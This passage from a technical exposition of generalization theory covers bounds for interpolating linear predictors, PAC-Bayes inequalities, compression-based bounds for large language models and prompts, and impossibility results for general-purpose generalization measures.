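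3. On the sample, the junk part cancels a tenth of the signal error, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.9² × 50σ² ≈ 40.5σ². On new inputs it cancels nothing, and the mean squared error is 50σ².
4. The gap is about 9.5σ². As n grows, it increases like √(n/v).

Uniform convergence over the whole ball therefore still fails despite the one-sided objection. But this predictor has an empirical risk of about 41σ², including the label noise, so no sensible training procedure would return it.

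### Counting only predictors with no training error

This suggests taking the supremum only over weight vectors that fit the sample exactly:

sup L(w), over all w with L̂(w) = 0 and length at most B.

The set of such vectors depends on the sample, but the restriction is standard. We already used it to get a smaller bound for filters that make no mistakes.

For the junk-features problem, Zhou and colleagues calculated this supremum exactly in the limit. If B is α times the length of the shortest exact fit, the highest risk is α²σ². Any other exact fit differs from the shortest one by a vector whose predictions are all zero on the sample, and such a vector can add at most about v/n to the risk per unit of squared length. The shortest fit has squared length σ²n/v, so an exact fit α times as long exceeds it in squared length by (α² − 1)σ²n/v, which adds at most (α² − 1)σ² to the risk.

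An exact fit whose weight vector is 10% longer than the shortest therefore has a risk of at most 1.21σ². This is useful for training methods that find a short exact fit but not the shortest. The bound requires both an exact fit and a limit on length, because exact fits of unlimited length can have arbitrarily high risk, and the ball also contains the predictor with the gap of 9.5σ², which does not fit the data exactly.

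Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to many other regression problems with normally distributed inputs. With high probability, every exact fit of length at most B has a risk of at most

(1 + γ) · B² · E‖x‖² / n,

where E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of an input and γ tends to zero as n grows. Apart from γ, this is the square of WR/√n, the Rademacher bound for linear predictors. In the example with one signal feature, it gives 100σ² × 101/10,000 = 1.01σ², almost exactly the true risk.

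The constant has to be close to 1 for this to work. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier bound of the same form, for much more general data, contained a factor of 200,000 times the cube of ln n. Koehler and colleagues' proof assumes normally distributed inputs, though they expect a sharp bound to hold more generally.

Negrea and colleagues analyze a similar regression problem using a surrogate, the shortest weight vector that fits the noise-free labels. The surrogate's risk and empirical risk are both close to σ², so the gap between them is close to zero. The σ² in the original predictor's gap comes from the last term of their decomposition, the difference between the two predictors' empirical risks. Uniform convergence can therefore be part of an explanation here, but the class must be chosen much more carefully than in the classical theory.

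### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the gap averaged over a probability distribution on predictors, rather than the gap of a single predictor. Before seeing the sample, we fix a distribution π over H, called the prior. After seeing it, we choose any distribution ρ over H, called the posterior, which need not come from Bayes's rule. The bound applies to the average risk when we draw a new predictor from ρ for each prediction.

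For losses in [0,1] and any λ > 0 fixed in advance, a version due to Catoni states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

average of L(h) − L̂(h) over ρ ≤ λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

The relative entropy KL(ρ, π) grows as ρ concentrates on predictors to which π gives little probability. Moving this term to the left side of the bound gives a limit on the supremum, over all distributions ρ, of λ times the average gap minus KL(ρ, π). PAC-Bayes is therefore a form of uniform deviation with a penalty for distance from the prior. The proof resembles that of the mutual-information bound.

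1. For one fixed predictor, the mean of exp(λ × gap) over samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)), from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so this also holds when we average over predictors drawn from π.
2. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp(λ × gap) over π is at most exp(λ²/(8n))/δ.
3. For any sample, the logarithm of this average equals the largest value, over all ρ, of λ times the average gap minus KL(ρ, π). Rearranging gives the bound.

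If ρ always returns one predictor h and the prior π gives it probability p(h), then KL(ρ, π) = ln(1/p(h)). Choosing the best λ then gives the union bound with weights fixed in advance.

A spread-out posterior can give a smaller bound. With a uniform prior over the million spam thresholds, a posterior on a single threshold has a KL divergence from the prior of ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, while a uniform posterior over 5,000 neighbouring thresholds has a divergence of only ln 200 ≈ 5.3. For 1,000 emails, this lowers the margin from 0.092 to 0.064. Grouping thresholds gave the same reduction earlier, but here no explicit groups are needed.

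Fixing λ in advance is inconvenient because its best value depends on KL(ρ, π). *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' answers, uses a newer version of the bound in which λ can be chosen after seeing the data, without making the bound looser.

Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. The right-hand side of Catoni's bound depends on ρ but not on the sample, and the proof works equally well for L̂(h) − L(h). If ρ is concentrated near the linear classifier trained on S, classifiers drawn from ρ get almost everything wrong on the reversed sample S′, so the right-hand side must be almost 1 for S′ and therefore for S. The bound can be small only if ρ is spread out enough that classifiers drawn from it no longer misclassify S′, and such a ρ is in effect a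 surrogate.

### Bounds from compressed models

Most of the recent non-vacuous bounds for large models use a prior based on description length. If a code fixed in advance can describe a predictor in b bits, we can give it a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ. The margin is then √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ). *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) emphasises that such a bound depends on the chosen predictor only through its prior probability and its empirical performance, so it holds for any training method.

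Unlike a bound on the whole class, a compression bound can be smaller for real labels than for random ones. Suppose a network fits n random labels from ten categories. Anyone with the network and the images can recover the labels, so describing the network usually takes at least about n log₂ 10 bits. The margin is then at least about √(ln 10 / 2) ≈ 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for labels that can't be predicted. A network that fits real labels may have a much shorter description.

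For language models, the amount of training text usually grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, if we treat the tokens as independent and the loss as lying in [0,1], the margin is about 0.26 for a model that compresses to 4 bits per parameter and about 0.13 for one that compresses to 1 bit. The number of parameters cancels out, so the margin improves with scale only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter or the bound uses some other property of the loss.

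Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used the second approach in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, without assuming that tokens are independent. Their inequality takes into account the variance of the loss. Both this variance and the performance lost by storing parameters with fewer bits fall as models grow, so their bounds become stronger with scale.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) obtained the best bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. They describe a model by its training data instead of its parameters.

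1. A student model and a decoder start from the same initial weights and the same random seed. A teacher model learns from real text.
2. At each step, the student generates candidate batches of text. The teacher accepts one by a rule that makes the accepted batch look like a random draw from the teacher.
3. The code records only which candidate the teacher accepted. This takes about as many bits as the relative entropy between teacher and student, which is small when they already agree.
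4. The student trains on the accepted batch. The decoder regenerates the same batch from the seed and the recorded number, and so can repeat the whole training run.

The length of the code doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. For language models trained with the efficient ratio of text to parameters, the code comes to about 1 bit per parameter, and the bound on the gap shrinks as a power of the model's size. This bound is tighter than the one from storing each parameter in 4 bits, even assuming that this storage causes no errors. The code also gets longer when a model trains repeatedly on the same text, so the bound predicts gradual overfitting.

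The guarantee applies to the student, which is a different model from the teacher, though their losses are close. These language models also don't fit their training text exactly, so the bounds don't directly explain the networks in the random-label experiments.

Similar methods work for smaller changes to a model. In the bound for reinforcement learning, the complexity term covers only the change from the pre-trained model, which is easier to compress than the whole model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives bounds for prompts chosen by their performance on a sample. A uniform prior over prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives a margin of 0.76 for 1,000 examples. If a better prior gave each token in the chosen prompt a probability of about 1/10, the margin would fall to 0.34.

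The bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, but it is small only if the prior suits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that statistical theory doesn't explain why short descriptions should fit real data well.

### Limits on general-purpose bounds

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues asked whether one formula could accurately estimate the risk for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They first considered formulas that use only the sample, the chosen predictor and the class. The following simplified argument shows why this is difficult.

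1. Suppose C(h, S) is an upper bound on the risk of any filter h that makes no mistakes on the sample S, and that it never fails.
2. Consider the rule that returns, among the filters with no mistakes, one with the smallest value of C.
3. Let the class shatter 2,000 emails, of which the sample contains at most 1,000. As we saw when showing that no rule can learn a class of infinite VC dimension, some true labelling gives this rule an expected risk of at least 1/4.
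4. The filter that gives the true labels also makes no mistakes on the sample, so its value of C is at least as large as that of the filter the rule returns. Its bound therefore averages at least 1/4, although its risk is 0.

If another algorithm returns the true filter, the bound is much too high. Gastpar and colleagues proved that, for a class of VC dimension d and a sample of at most d/2 examples, any such formula is wrong by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

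A formula could also take the learning algorithm into account. This works for an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same filter, because that filter's empirical risk is an accurate estimate of its true risk. But Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns well on some rich classes, no formula for it is accurate on every distribution.

One example uses parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. Suppose two parity functions fit a small sample and the algorithm returns one of them. Its risk is 0 if it is the true function and 1/2 if the other one is. The algorithm and the sample are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the risk based on them must be off by at least 1/4 in one case. In a similar problem with 11 labels, the functions disagree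 on 10/11 of inputs, and the unavoidable error in the estimate is about 0.45.

These results don't rule out a tight bound for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for one. They think the first result covers VC and Rademacher bounds, and some PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, when applied to large networks, but acknowledge that other researchers disagree about which bounds it covers. Koehler and colleagues' bound is nearly exact for weight vectors that fit noisy labels, but only because it assumes normally distributed inputs, a linear relationship and zero training error.
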